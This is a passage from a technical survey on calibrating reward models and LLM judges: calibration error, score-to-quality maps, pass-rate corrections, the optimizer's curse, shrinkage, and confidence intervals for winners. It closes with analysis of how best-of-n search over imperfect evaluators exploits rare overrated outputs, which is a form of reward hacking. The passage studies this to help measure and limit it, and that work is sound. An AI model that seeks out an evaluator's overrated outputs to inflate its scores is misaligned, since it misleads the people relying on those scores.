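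Thies and colleagues prove that a model's probabilities can be calibrated for the order within a subset of items but not for which items are the top k, and vice versa. For example, a reward model can give calibrated probabilities for pairs but be wrong about how likely its winner is to be the best of ten. The researchers also found that existing reward models' calibration on a popular benchmark correlated strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy. These tests covered only the probabilities of rankings, so they aren't evidence about whether scores reflect absolute quality.

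### Expected calibration error

The usual measure for either kind is expected calibration error. To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by their stated probability, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin, take the difference between the average stated probability and the share of predictions that came true, ignoring the sign. Then average the differences, weighting each bin b by its number of predictions n_b out of the total N:

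ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share that came true in b − average stated probability in b|

If 100 predictions average 90% confidence and 80 of them come true, while another 100 average 60% and 62 come true, the error is (10 + 2)/2 = 6 percentage points.

Because bins are weighted by size, a large error in a small bin barely changes the total. Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 answers and states an average probability of 90% for the top ten, of which only four are correct. This adds just half a percentage point to the expected calibration error, but someone who picks one of those ten at random has a 60% chance of getting a wrong answer. This may partly explain why the measure barely predicted optimization results in Wen and colleagues' tests.

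In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a low calibration error for preferences. They trained a reward model on about 186,000 exchanges between real users and chatbots. A language model had classified each user's reaction on a four-level scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and WildReward's score is the expected level. To test it, they took pairs of answers from RM-Bench and converted the score gap in each pair into a probability, using half the pairs to fit the conversion and the other half to measure the error. WildReward's error was 2.76%, against 8.81% for ArmoRM. The size of the gap also helped to identify doubtful verdicts. WildReward's two versions ranked 77% and 78% of all these pairs correctly, but accuracy rose to 87% on the roughly half of pairs with a gap above 0.2.

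In a separate test, Peng and colleagues checked whether scores are comparable across prompts. They took 948 exchanges with a clearly positive or negative reaction and measured how often an answer with a positive reaction outscored one with a negative reaction, regardless of which prompts they answered. WildReward did significantly better than reward models trained on comparisons, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from the same collection of conversations and much the same labelling process as its training data. The test also measures only whether scores put answers in the right order, not whether the level of the scores is accurate. Scores that do well on it are suitable for a single conversion to true quality across all prompts, but someone still has to fit that conversion.

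*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports level errors. Its evaluator, OPRM, assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 9. The test grouped the grades into bad (1–3), normal (4–6) and good (7–9) and compared these groups with quality labels verified by GPT-4o and people.

| Evaluator | Kind of calibration | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| WildReward | Preference | 2.76% |
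| ArmoRM | Preference | 8.81% |
| Qwen2.5-32B before reward training | Level | 26.72% |
| OPRM-32B, trained on comparisons | Level | 10.62% |
| OPRM-32B, trained with quality labels as well | Level | 5.18% |

WildReward's 2.76% doesn't make it better calibrated than OPRM, because the two figures answer different questions on different data.

Training on comparisons alone reduced OPRM's error considerably, even though comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores. This is probably because OPRM's scale has fixed ends and the underlying language model already associates a 2 with poor work and an 8 with good work. Adding labels of bad, normal and good during training halved the remaining error and raised the share of answers in the right group from 81.0% to 90.9%. It also made the ranking slightly worse, with accuracy on RewardBench's pairs falling from 91.3% to 88.9%.

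### Good rankings with the wrong level

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, found a similar trade-off in an LLM judge. Their method, RubricForge, starts with a generic grading rubric for the judge, shows a language model the cases the judge got wrong and their true outcomes, and asks for a better rubric. It keeps the version that agrees best with a validation set.

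In one test, Quinn and colleagues used WebShop, a simulated online shop. An agent (a language model that takes actions) buys a product, and the simulator scores from 0 to 1 how well the purchase matches the customer's request. On 56 graded attempts, the judge's rank correlation with the true scores was higher with the RubricForge rubric than with the generic one (0.410 against 0.370), but so was its average absolute error (0.336 against 0.288). Quinn and colleagues explain that the RubricForge rubric produced more decisive grades, such as 0.2 and 1.0, while the true scores varied more smoothly.

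The evidence that the judge's absolute scores are less accurate is stronger than the evidence that its ranking is better. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 0.018 to 0.083. Quinn and colleagues give no test for the difference in ranking, and with 56 cases a correlation of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.12, so a gain of 0.04 could easily be noise. They recommend using the judge to compare agents, but not to estimate absolute scores.

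The judge of decompiled code described earlier had a rank correlation of 0.77 with a human rater, but the improvement it reported from tidying the code was 2.8 times as large as the rater's. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* gives their average grades on a scale from 1 to 5. The rater gave the original code 3.00 and the tidied code 4.25, while the judge gave them 1.30 and 4.75. The judge was therefore 0.5 points higher than the rater on the tidied code but 1.7 points lower on the original. Correcting the judge's grades with a straight line through these averages would shrink every gap between them to 36% of its size. Using that line would be unwise, because it rests on 20 pairs and one rater who had no experience of reverse engineering and whose repeat ratings differed from the first by almost a point on average.

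There is much more data on judges of search results. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues had four small language models (3 to 8 billion parameters) grade how relevant passages were to search queries. They compared the grades with human labels from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant) in two public collections. Depending on the model and collection, 45–67% of the grades were too high and only 5–12% were too low. The average grade was 0.46 to 0.90 points too high. Most errors were mild, with irrelevant passages getting a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3.

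Yu and colleagues also showed the same models pairs of passages with different human labels, in both orders. In 24–45% of pairs, the models contradicted themselves when the order changed, and Yu and colleagues counted these pairs as ties. Of the remaining choices, 85–93% were right. So these models are fairly good at judging which of two passages is more relevant if the user discards inconsistent verdicts, but their grades exaggerate how relevant passages are. The models' confidence didn't help identify wrong grades, because it was nearly as high for those as for right ones. Larger models may inflate grades less.

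### Fitting a map from scores to quality

The usual remedy starts with an anchor set, a sample of candidates that have both a score and a true evaluation. The user fits a function g that turns scores into estimates of true quality, then applies it to new candidates. The anchors should come from the same generator as the new candidates, and from the same kind of prompts. Three common methods make different assumptions about g.

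**Platt scaling** converts a score s into the probability that an answer is right, for outcomes that are either right or wrong. The probability is σ(a·s + b), where σ is the logistic function and a and b are chosen to make the anchor labels as probable as possible. If a is 1.2 and b is −3, a score of 2.5 gives a 50% probability and a score of 4 gives 86%. The method needs few labels because it fits only two numbers, but its estimates will be inaccurate if the true relation between score and probability doesn't follow a logistic curve. Peng and colleagues applied it to differences between scores, so their result is about preferences, not absolute quality.

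**Isotonic regression** assumes only that quality doesn't fall as the score rises. It finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the anchors. It sorts the anchors by score, and wherever the true quality falls from one to the next, it merges them and uses their average. Anchors with true grades of 3, 5, 4, 6 and 8, in order of score, become 3, 4.5, 4.5, 6 and 8. The highest estimates can depend on very few labels. The final 8 here comes from just one, and a new candidate with an even higher score would normally get 8 as well.

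**Quantile matching** replaces each of the judge's grades with the human grade at the same percentile. If 70% of a judge's grades are 8 or lower and 70% of human grades are 6 or lower, the judge's 8 becomes a 6. The formula is g(s) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(s)), where F_J(s) is the share of the judge's grades at or below s and F_H⁻¹ gives the human grade at that share. The judge's highest grade always becomes the highest human grade in the anchor set, even if the judge gives that grade often.

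Quantile matching also ignores which human grade belongs to which candidate, because it compares only the two distributions. Even if a judge graded at random, its corrected grades would match the human distribution perfectly, and the candidates it happened to grade highest would get the best human grades. Quantile matching is therefore unsuitable for estimating the quality of a single high-scoring candidate. Suppose judge and human grades are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. A candidate that the judge places two standard deviations above average will, on average, be only one standard deviation above average by human grades. Quantile matching would still place it two above, while isotonic regression would place it about one above, because it estimates the average human grade at each score.

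*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets of human grades from 1 to 5, using four LLM judges. The paper's own version of quantile matching, which updates the map after each new label, ranked first overall. It reduced the median absolute error from about 0.77 grades to 0.53 and raised exact agreement with the human grades from 42% to 55%. Its clearest advantage was in reproducing the distribution of human grades, which is what it optimizes. A method that adjusts new grades using labelled examples had a slightly lower absolute error, at 0.52.

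The method mattered less than the task. On four datasets, most methods came close to their best results with a quarter of the labels or less. On BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own grading rubric, none reached the same standard. Subasic and colleagues therefore recommend a separate map for each task or attribute, such as one for coherence and another for relevance.

Their results also suggest that a modest anchor set is enough for an average correction. For methods fitted all at once, ten times as many labels reduced the error by only 4.3%. Always stopping after 200 labels typically gave an error 5–6% higher than the best point in the same run, and stopping after 100 gave one about 9% higher. Both rules beat five automatic methods of detecting when the map had settled. But these errors are averages over all candidates, and a random anchor set of 200 contains only about two from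 the top 1%.

### When calibration changes the order

Applying the same strictly increasing function g to every candidate's score does not change the ranking, so the best-of-n winner stays the same. Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever a is positive. Isotonic regression and quantile matching can have flat stretches, which create ties but never reverse the order of two candidates, and the raw scores can break those ties. So none of these methods can fix a poor ranking. In Subasic and colleagues' experiments, the median rank correlation with human grades was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

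Separate maps for each prompt also preserve the order of the answers to any one prompt, but they can reorder answers to different prompts. This reordering is useful with Bradley-Terry scores, which include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Finding each constant takes at least one true evaluation per prompt, so most users fit one map to all prompts. Its estimates can be right on average but wrong for every prompt. Suppose that answers with a score of 3 come equally from easy prompts, where 90% of them are correct, and hard prompts, where 50% are. The shared map gives 70%, which is 20 points off in both cases. Thies and colleagues describe the same problem in weather forecasting, where days with a 30% forecast of rain can be a mixture of days with a 20% chance and days with a 40% chance.

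Using different maps for groups of answers within a pool can change the winner. If a long answer scores 7 and a short one scores 6, but the anchors show that long answers score 2 points too high, the corrected scores are 5 and 6 and the short answer wins. Yu and colleagues found that summarizing a passage while preserving its meaning lowered the judges' relevance grades, and that expanding one tended to raise the grade if it had been low. A single map can't correct an error that depends on length, because two passages with the same score may need different corrections.

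Group maps can also make a ranking worse if there are few anchors. With 20 anchors per group and errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated difference between two groups has a standard error of 0.32 points. If the top candidates' scores are closer together than that, the correction may reorder them at random. It's worth testing the corrected ranking on fresh labels before using it for selection.

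### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Often the user doesn't need the quality of any one output, only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. If a judge passes or fails each answer, two error rates are enough to correct its pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If q is the true share of good outputs, the judge's pass rate is

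pass rate = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for q gives

q = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. With a pass rate of 80%, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the true rate is 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 769 are good and 231 bad. The judge passes 731 of the good ones and 69 of the bad ones, 800 in total.

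The correction is accurate only if the error rates are, and using the judge to select answers changes those rates. Suppose the user draws several answers to each prompt and keeps one that the judge passes. On a prompt where every answer is bad, a judge with a specificity of 0.70 rejects both of two answers 49% of the time and all three of three answers 34% of the time, if its errors are independent. As the user draws more answers, the bad ones that are kept are increasingly those the judge wrongly passes. If specificity falls to 0.40 and sensitivity stays at 0.95, an 80% pass rate means a true rate of 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. The old specificity would give 77%. If the user redraws until the judge passes an answer, the pass rate is 100%, specificity is 0 and sensitivity is 1, so the formula divides zero by zero.

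The smaller the denominator, the more the correction magnifies noise. At 0.65, an error of one point in the pass rate becomes 1.5 points in the estimate, and at 0.35 it becomes 2.9. In Quinn and colleagues' other test, the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, was too weak for its scores to be corrected. The test used 62 customer-service conversations from the benchmark τ-bench, and the agent had succeeded in 10 of them. With either rubric, the judge passed only 2 of the 10 successes. It also passed 9 of the 52 failures with the generic rubric and 6 with the RubricForge one.

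The raw pass rates of 18% and 13% are close to the true 16%, but only because wrong passes made up for missed successes. The correction formula divides by 0.03 for the generic rubric and 0.08 for the RubricForge one, so one more pass in a new set of 62 conversations would raise the corrected success rate by 60 points with the generic rubric and 19 with RubricForge. No realistic number of labels would make the generic rubric useful for estimating a success rate.

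### Prediction-powered inference

A more direct method is to have people label a random sample of the outputs and use the average difference between their labels and the judge's scores as the correction. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If a judge scores N outputs and people label n of them, the estimate is

average judge score on all N + average of (true quality − judge score) on the n labelled outputs

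Suppose a judge gives 10,000 answers an average of 4.2, and on 200 random answers the human grades are 0.6 lower on average than the judge's. The estimate is then 4.2 − 0.6 = 3.6. The method works for grades as well as pass rates, and it doesn't assume that the judge's errors have any particular form. An unreliable judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, though a very bad judge can make it noisier than an estimate from the human labels alone. A refined version avoids this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight estimated from the labels. The weight shrinks towards zero when the judge is useless.

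Suppose people label 100 random outputs from a very large set, which the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 has also scored. The labels alone estimate the true rate of 77% with a standard error of 4.2 points. Estimating sensitivity and specificity from the same 100 labels and applying the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a standard error of 4.5 points, slightly worse than ignoring the judge. Prediction-powered inference gives 3.3 points, about the same as 166 labels would give without a judge.

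The Rogan-Gladen formula is still useful when the labels come from an earlier batch and only the share of good outputs has changed since then. Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same set of outputs whose average is being estimated. If a system returns best-of-n winners, people should label a random sample of winners, because labels on ordinary draws would give the wrong correction. The result estimates the average quality of the winners and doesn't guarantee the quality of any particular one.

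Anyone who reports a result from an LLM judge should therefore give the corrected average with its confidence interval, the number of labelled outputs, and how those outputs were chosen. They should also name the exact version of the judge and collect new labels when it changes. A new version can shift the grades enough to make an old correction useless, as Sunkavalli's essay study showed.

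## Why the winning candidate's score is too high

Suppose that among candidates of any given quality, an evaluator's errors average to zero. The winner's score will still tend to be too high, because a candidate is more likely to win when its error is positive.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a client who believes it is disappointed by that much on average. With ten options, the highest estimate averages 1.54.

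*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short general proof. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. So the winner's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, because the estimates don't affect which option is truly best. The winner's error must therefore average zero or more. The proof doesn't require errors to be normal or independent.

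The effect shrinks slowly as the options move further apart in value. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, the best one wins 92% of the time and the average disappointment is still 0.21. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, and Ben-Haim's notes still use those numbers. The old numbers match the gap between the chosen option's estimate and the value of the best option, which is smaller than the gap between that estimate and the chosen option's own value.

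Picking the highest-scoring candidate doesn't amplify errors that all candidates share, because only the part of the error that differs between candidates can help one of them win. If a reward model scores every answer to a prompt 2 points too high, the winner's score is too high by the same 2 points.

The name "optimizer's curse" echoes the winner's curse in auctions. Thaler (1988) credits the earlier idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Several companies bid for drilling rights that are worth the same to all of them, and each relies on its own unbiased estimate. The company with the highest estimate tends to win and to pay too much. A sensible bidder protects itself by bidding less than its estimate. The optimizer's curse differs in that one person estimates many items, without rivals, rather than many bidders estimating one item. Researchers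 often use "winner's curse" for both. For example, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-n as subject to the winner's curse.

### A worked example

Let a candidate's true quality q and the evaluator's error e be independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is s = q + e, which has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41.

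The highest of n independent standard normal draws averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1000. Multiplying these averages by √2 gives the winner's expected score. Because q and e have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, each accounts for half of a given score s on average, so a candidate with score s has expected quality s/2. The same holds for the winner, because once we know its score, the other candidates' scores carry no further information about its quality.

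| n | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality | Over-prediction | Expected quality of the best candidate in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selection keeps helping as the pool grows, and a quality of 2.29 is better than about 99% of ordinary draws. But the winner's score is twice its actual quality, however large the pool.

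The scores here are unbiased, since candidates with a true quality of 2 score 2 on average. But they are not level-calibrated, which would require candidates that score 2 to have an average quality of 2. Their average quality is only 1. A random candidate that scored 4.58 would be just as over-predicted as a winner with that score. Selection makes the problem visible because the winner's score is high every time.

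In a study of A/B tests, which randomly assign people to different versions of something to see which works best, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate two quantities that people confuse when discussing this bias. The selective winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus its own true value. The global winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option. The selective curse minus the global curse is the regret, which is how far the winner's true value falls below that of the best option. In the example with n = 10, the selective curse is 1.09, the global curse is 0.64 and the regret is 0.45. Unless the regret is zero, no single number can correctly estimate both the winner's value and the best option's value. In the example, the correct estimate for the winner is also 1.09, which is 0.45 too low as an estimate of the best candidate in the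 pool.

### How fast the over-prediction grows

Ma and Zhao prove a general law for errors that have mean zero and are sub-Gaussian with scale σ. Sub-Gaussian means that the average of e^(tε), where ε is the error, is at most e^(σ²t²/2) for every t, so large errors are about as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Mean-zero errors that never exceed B in either direction qualify with σ = B. In a pool of n candidates, the winner's expected over-prediction is then at most

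2σ√(ln n)

A standard argument gives this bound. The winner's over-prediction can't exceed M, the largest of zero and the n errors. For any positive t, e^(t·E[M]) is at most the average of e^(tM), which is at most (n + 1)·e^(σ²t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[M] ≤ ln(n + 1)/t + σ²t/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln(n + 1))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln(n + 1)). For pools of two or more, that is below 2σ√(ln n). The errors don't have to be independent.

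Ma and Zhao also show that the bound grows at the right rate. In some cases with independent normal errors, the over-prediction is at least (1 − 1/e)·σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/n), where e is now the constant 2.718 and Φ⁻¹ gives the percentiles of the standard normal distribution. For n = 100 and σ = 1, the lower bound is 1.47 and the upper bound 4.29, while the worked example gives 1.77. The upper bound is therefore too loose to use as a correction, but it does show that the size of the evaluator's errors matters more than the number of candidates. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises √(ln n), and so the upper bound, by only 41%. Halving the evaluator's errors halves the bound, while getting the same reduction from a smaller pool would mean cutting it from 1,000 candidates to about six.

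### Correcting the score by shrinkage

The remedy is to pull each score towards the average quality of ordinary candidates. Suppose quality has mean μ, and the error has mean zero and is independent of quality. Among all straight lines that predict q from s, the one with the smallest mean squared error passes through the two averages and has slope Cov(q, s)/Var(s). Since s = q + e and e is independent of q, Cov(q, s) is just Var(q). This gives

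estimated quality = μ + [Var(q)/Var(s)] × (s − μ)

The fraction in brackets is the score's reliability, which equals the squared correlation between score and quality. In the worked example it is 1/2, so the formula correctly converts an expected winning score of 3.55 into an expected quality of 1.77. When quality and error are both normal, the formula gives the exact average quality at each score. Otherwise, it gives the best straight-line approximation.

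Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian approach, which starts with a prior distribution for the true values, updates it with the estimates, and chooses the candidate with the highest updated mean. This removes the optimizer's curse if the prior and the error model are right. The updated mean already takes every score into account, and the scores alone determine the winner, so learning which candidate won adds no information.

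If every score has the same reliability, shrinkage leaves the order alone. Unequal noise can change the order. Take a prior mean of 5 and two candidates:

- The first scores 8 with reliability 0.5, so its estimate is 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5.
- The second scores 7 with reliability 0.9, so its estimate is 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8.

The second candidate is the better choice despite its lower score. Scores often differ in reliability. A judge may have graded some answers ten times and others once, and a surrogate usually predicts less accurately for designs unlike its training data.

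Ignoring differences in reliability does more harm in a large pool, because noisy scores are more spread out and produce higher maximums. Suppose quality has mean 0 and variance 1, and a pool contains 50 candidates scored with reliability 0.5 and 50 with reliability 0.9. The highest score averages 3.18 among the noisy candidates and 2.37 among the accurately scored ones, so a noisy candidate usually wins. Shrinkage reduces these averages to 1.59 and 2.13, so selecting on raw scores tends to pick the worse of the two top candidates.

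### When shrinkage fails

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because its formula needs a prior mean and two variances that the user isn't given. An error in the reliability matters most for the winner, because the formula multiplies that error by the distance between the score and the mean. In the worked example, using a reliability of 0.7 instead of 0.5 still over-predicts the winner's quality by 0.44 at n = 10 and by 0.92 at n = 1000. Regressing true quality on score in an anchor set estimates the slope directly. With 100 anchors, the slope's standard error in this example is 0.05, which produces an error of 0.23 in the predicted quality of a typical winner among 1,000. In large online experiments, Mudd et al. (2025) give each experiment its own shrinkage factor, which makes the result less sensitive to the choice of prior.

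The prior mean is a bigger problem with Bradley-Terry scores, because they include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Shrinking the winner's score towards the pool average can estimate how much better the winner is than an ordinary answer to that prompt, if the unit is right, but it can't estimate how good either answer is in absolute terms.

One map for all prompts can also be right for ordinary answers and wrong for winners. In the previous section's example, answers that score 3 come equally from easy prompts, where 90% of them are correct, and hard prompts, where 50% are, so the map gives a score of 3 a 70% chance of being correct. Suppose a score of 3 beats 80% of answers to an easy prompt and 99% of answers to a hard one. In best-of-10, an answer that scores 3 wins if the other nine all score lower, which happens 13% of the time on the easy prompt and 91% of the time on the hard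 one. Hard prompts therefore produce 87% of the winners that score 3, which lowers the share of these winners that are correct to 55%.

Ma and Zhao used 120 true evaluations of random candidates to give each prediction a lower bound that true quality was supposed to fall below at most 20% of the time. The bounds stayed within that limit for new random candidates, but in the worst configuration 99% of the winning candidates fell below theirs.

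Heavy-tailed errors also break the formula. Suppose 1% of candidates trigger a fault in the evaluator that raises the standard deviation of its error from 1 to 10. Quality still has variance 1, and the overall reliability is now 0.33. A pool of 1,000 contains about ten of these candidates, and one of them nearly always wins, typically with a score around 15. The formula estimates its quality at 5. Its actual expected quality is 15/101, or about 0.15, because error accounts for 100 of the 101 units of variance in these candidates' scores. This winner is worse than the usual winner of a pool of ten, so searching a larger pool can lower true quality, as the next section discusses.

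Errors may also depend on a candidate's quality, in which case the winner's score may be too high or too low. A judge that compresses the scale scores its best candidates too low, and the right correction may be to stretch its scores. Ma and Zhao tested surrogates that predict how well a machine-learning model will perform with given training settings, and counted a result as over-predicted if the prediction exceeded the truth by more than 5% of the range. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models over-predicted up to 33% of ordinary candidates, but the share of winners they over-predicted fell to zero as the pool grew. These models predict by averaging results they have already seen, so they probably over-predict poor candidates more than good ones.

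Linear surrogates were less predictable. Two that were fitted with the same recipe over-predicted 24.7% and 25.2% of ordinary candidates, but in pools of 1,000, the first never over-predicted its winner and the second always did. Another surrogate was trained only on the worse half of the candidates, so it had to extrapolate to score the good ones. It predicted 0.43 for its choice, and the true value was 0.34.

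Adaptive search adds a further problem because the formula's mean and reliability describe ordinary draws from the generator. An adaptive search produces candidates similar to ones that already scored well, so they come from a different distribution, and the reward model's errors on them are often larger.

### Confidence intervals for winners

Statisticians have also developed intervals for a winner's true value that need no prior. The ordinary 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that this interval fails for a winner because the candidate that wins is likely to be one whose estimate is unusually high. If all candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the winner's ordinary interval contains the true value 78% of the time with 10 candidates and 8% with 100.

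The alternative methods treat each score as one draw from a distribution centred on the value we want to measure. That describes a noisy laboratory measurement well, but a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring it again doesn't average out the error. If an LLM judge grades an answer repeatedly, an interval based on the spread of its grades covers the judge's long-run average grade, which may be far from the answer's true quality.

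The simplest valid method widens all the candidates' intervals until there is a 95% probability that every one contains its candidate's true score. For 100 independent candidates, each interval must extend about 3.5 standard errors on each side, and the winner's interval is still centred on its inflated score. The conditional method of Andrews and colleagues instead uses the distribution of the winner's score given that it won. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) defines this method's 95% interval using the 2.5% and 97.5% points of that distribution.

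With independent normal errors and the other scores held fixed, the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's score. We can estimate the winner's true value as the one at which a winning score is equally likely to be above or below the observed score. If the winner scores 3.0 with a standard error of 1 and the runner-up scores 0, the cut-off hardly matters and the estimate stays at 3.0. The estimate falls to 2.7 if the runner-up scores 2.0, and to −3.8 if the runner-up scores 2.9. That last value is implausibly low, and it shows how little we can learn from a narrow win without a prior. Narrow wins are common in best-of-n. In the worked example with n = 100, the top two scores are about 0.5 apart on average.

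A hybrid method limits this behaviour. It first builds intervals that hold for all candidates together, then corrects for selection on the assumption that those intervals contain the true values (*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, 2024). This weakens the guarantee. According to *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), the hybrid interval contains the true value in 95% of all repetitions, but not necessarily in 95% of those in which a particular candidate won. Berman and colleagues found it more stable than resampling methods but too wide in their simulations. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* proposes intervals that narrow towards the ordinary ones when the other candidates are clearly worse.

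Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, change the selection itself by adding a controlled amount of randomness when choosing the top candidates. They report that this method chooses nearly as well as ordinary top-k selection and gives shorter intervals than existing methods. One intended use is estimating the abilities of the top models on a leaderboard.

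The best correction depends on what the user wants to know. Berman and colleagues compared methods for two options whose true means differed by between 0 and 0.8 standard deviations of the individual outcomes. When the options were similar, the least biased estimate of the winner's value came from cross-fitting, which chooses a winner with one part of the data, estimates its value with the rest, then swaps the parts and averages the results. At a difference of 0.8, the uncorrected estimate did best. It was also the best way to choose between the options, because it uses all the data to make the choice. Removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable, and Berman and colleagues warn that this can leave a manager unable to tell whether the winner beats the version already in use.

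## Choosing how many candidates to search

Drawing more candidates raises the winner's score on average with any evaluator. In the previous section's worked example, it also raised the winner's true quality, so the inflated score made the winner look better than it was but didn't make the choice worse. With other kinds of error, a larger pool gives a worse winner, and this can happen even when the evaluator ranks nearly every pair correctly.

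### A 98% accurate evaluator that fails under search

For any answer a language model might give to a prompt, let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower. Suppose that an answer's true quality equals u, except that the 1% of answers with the highest scores have a quality of 0, perhaps because they contain a phrase that the evaluator badly overrates.

The evaluator correctly orders two random answers when both come from the lower 99%, which happens with probability 0.9801. It orders them wrongly when exactly one is faulty, which happens with probability 0.0198. In the remaining cases both answers have a quality of 0, so the pair doesn't count. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 0.9801/0.9999, or 98.0%.

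In best-of-n, the winner's u is below x only if all n answers are below x, which has probability xⁿ. The winner's u therefore has density n·xⁿ⁻¹, and its average true quality is

∫ x · n·xⁿ⁻¹ dx from 0 to 0.99 = n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹

The factor n/(n + 1) is what best-of-n would achieve without the fault. The factor 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ is the damage from the fault.

| n | Winner's average u | Chance that the winner is faulty | Winner's average true quality |
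|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 26% | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 300 | 0.997 | 95% | 0.05 |

Going from n to n + 1 candidates multiplies the average quality by 0.99(n + 1)²/(n(n + 2)), which is above 1 only when (n + 1)² is below 100. Quality therefore peaks at n = 9 and n = 10, which tie exactly. From n = 69 on, best-of-n is worse than taking a single answer at random.

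For a faulty share a, the same calculation gives a best n of about 1/√a and a pairwise accuracy of (1 − a)/(1 + a). Cutting the faulty share a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, raises accuracy to 99.98% but increases the best n only tenfold, from about 10 to about 100.

You can't detect this fault from accuracy alone. By the formula from Wen and colleagues given earlier, an evaluator with 98% accuracy and independent, normally distributed errors achieves 99.8% of the improvement from perfect selection at every n. Testing ten random answers would probably miss the fault too, since they would include a faulty answer less than 10% of the time. Labelling the ten highest-scoring answers out of 200 would usually expose it, because on average two of them would be worthless, and those two would be ranked at the top.

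### Which errors make search harmful

For any evaluator, let r(u) be the average true quality of the answers at position u in the score ranking, where u runs from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). The average true quality of best-of-n is then ∫ r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du from 0 to 1. As n grows, the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ moves towards u = 1, so the result depends increasingly on the few answers with the highest scores. More search always helps if r rises all the way to u = 1, but if r falls near the top, more search does harm beyond some n.

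If a reward model's errors are independent and normal, true quality r always rises with more search. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that their reward models' errors can't all have been of this kind, because true quality fell under heavy search.

One alternative is heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. In the previous section's example, where 1% of candidates have errors ten times as large as the rest, the winner's average quality peaks at about 1.3 with a pool of around 50, then drops to about 0.2 at 1,000 as those candidates increasingly rank first. Khalaf and colleagues cite work by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showing that reinforcement learning can still exploit a reward model with heavy-tailed errors even with a KL penalty.

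### Laws for how true quality rises and falls

Measuring the rise and fall directly would take an enormous number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this by letting a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They used its verdicts to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, selected answers with the small models, and used the large model's scores as true quality. For best-of-n, the gain in true quality over ordinary answers followed

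gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. At first the gain grows in proportion to d. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and is back to zero at d = α/β.

This formula was chosen based on results up to n = 1000, about 6 nats. It then predicted the results of best-of-n well up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Both of its constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the peak could be predicted for a new size.

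The formula is less helpful for choosing n in a new setting, because small changes in the constants can greatly change the best n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or n of about 150. Halving β moves the peak to 16 nats, or n of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain.

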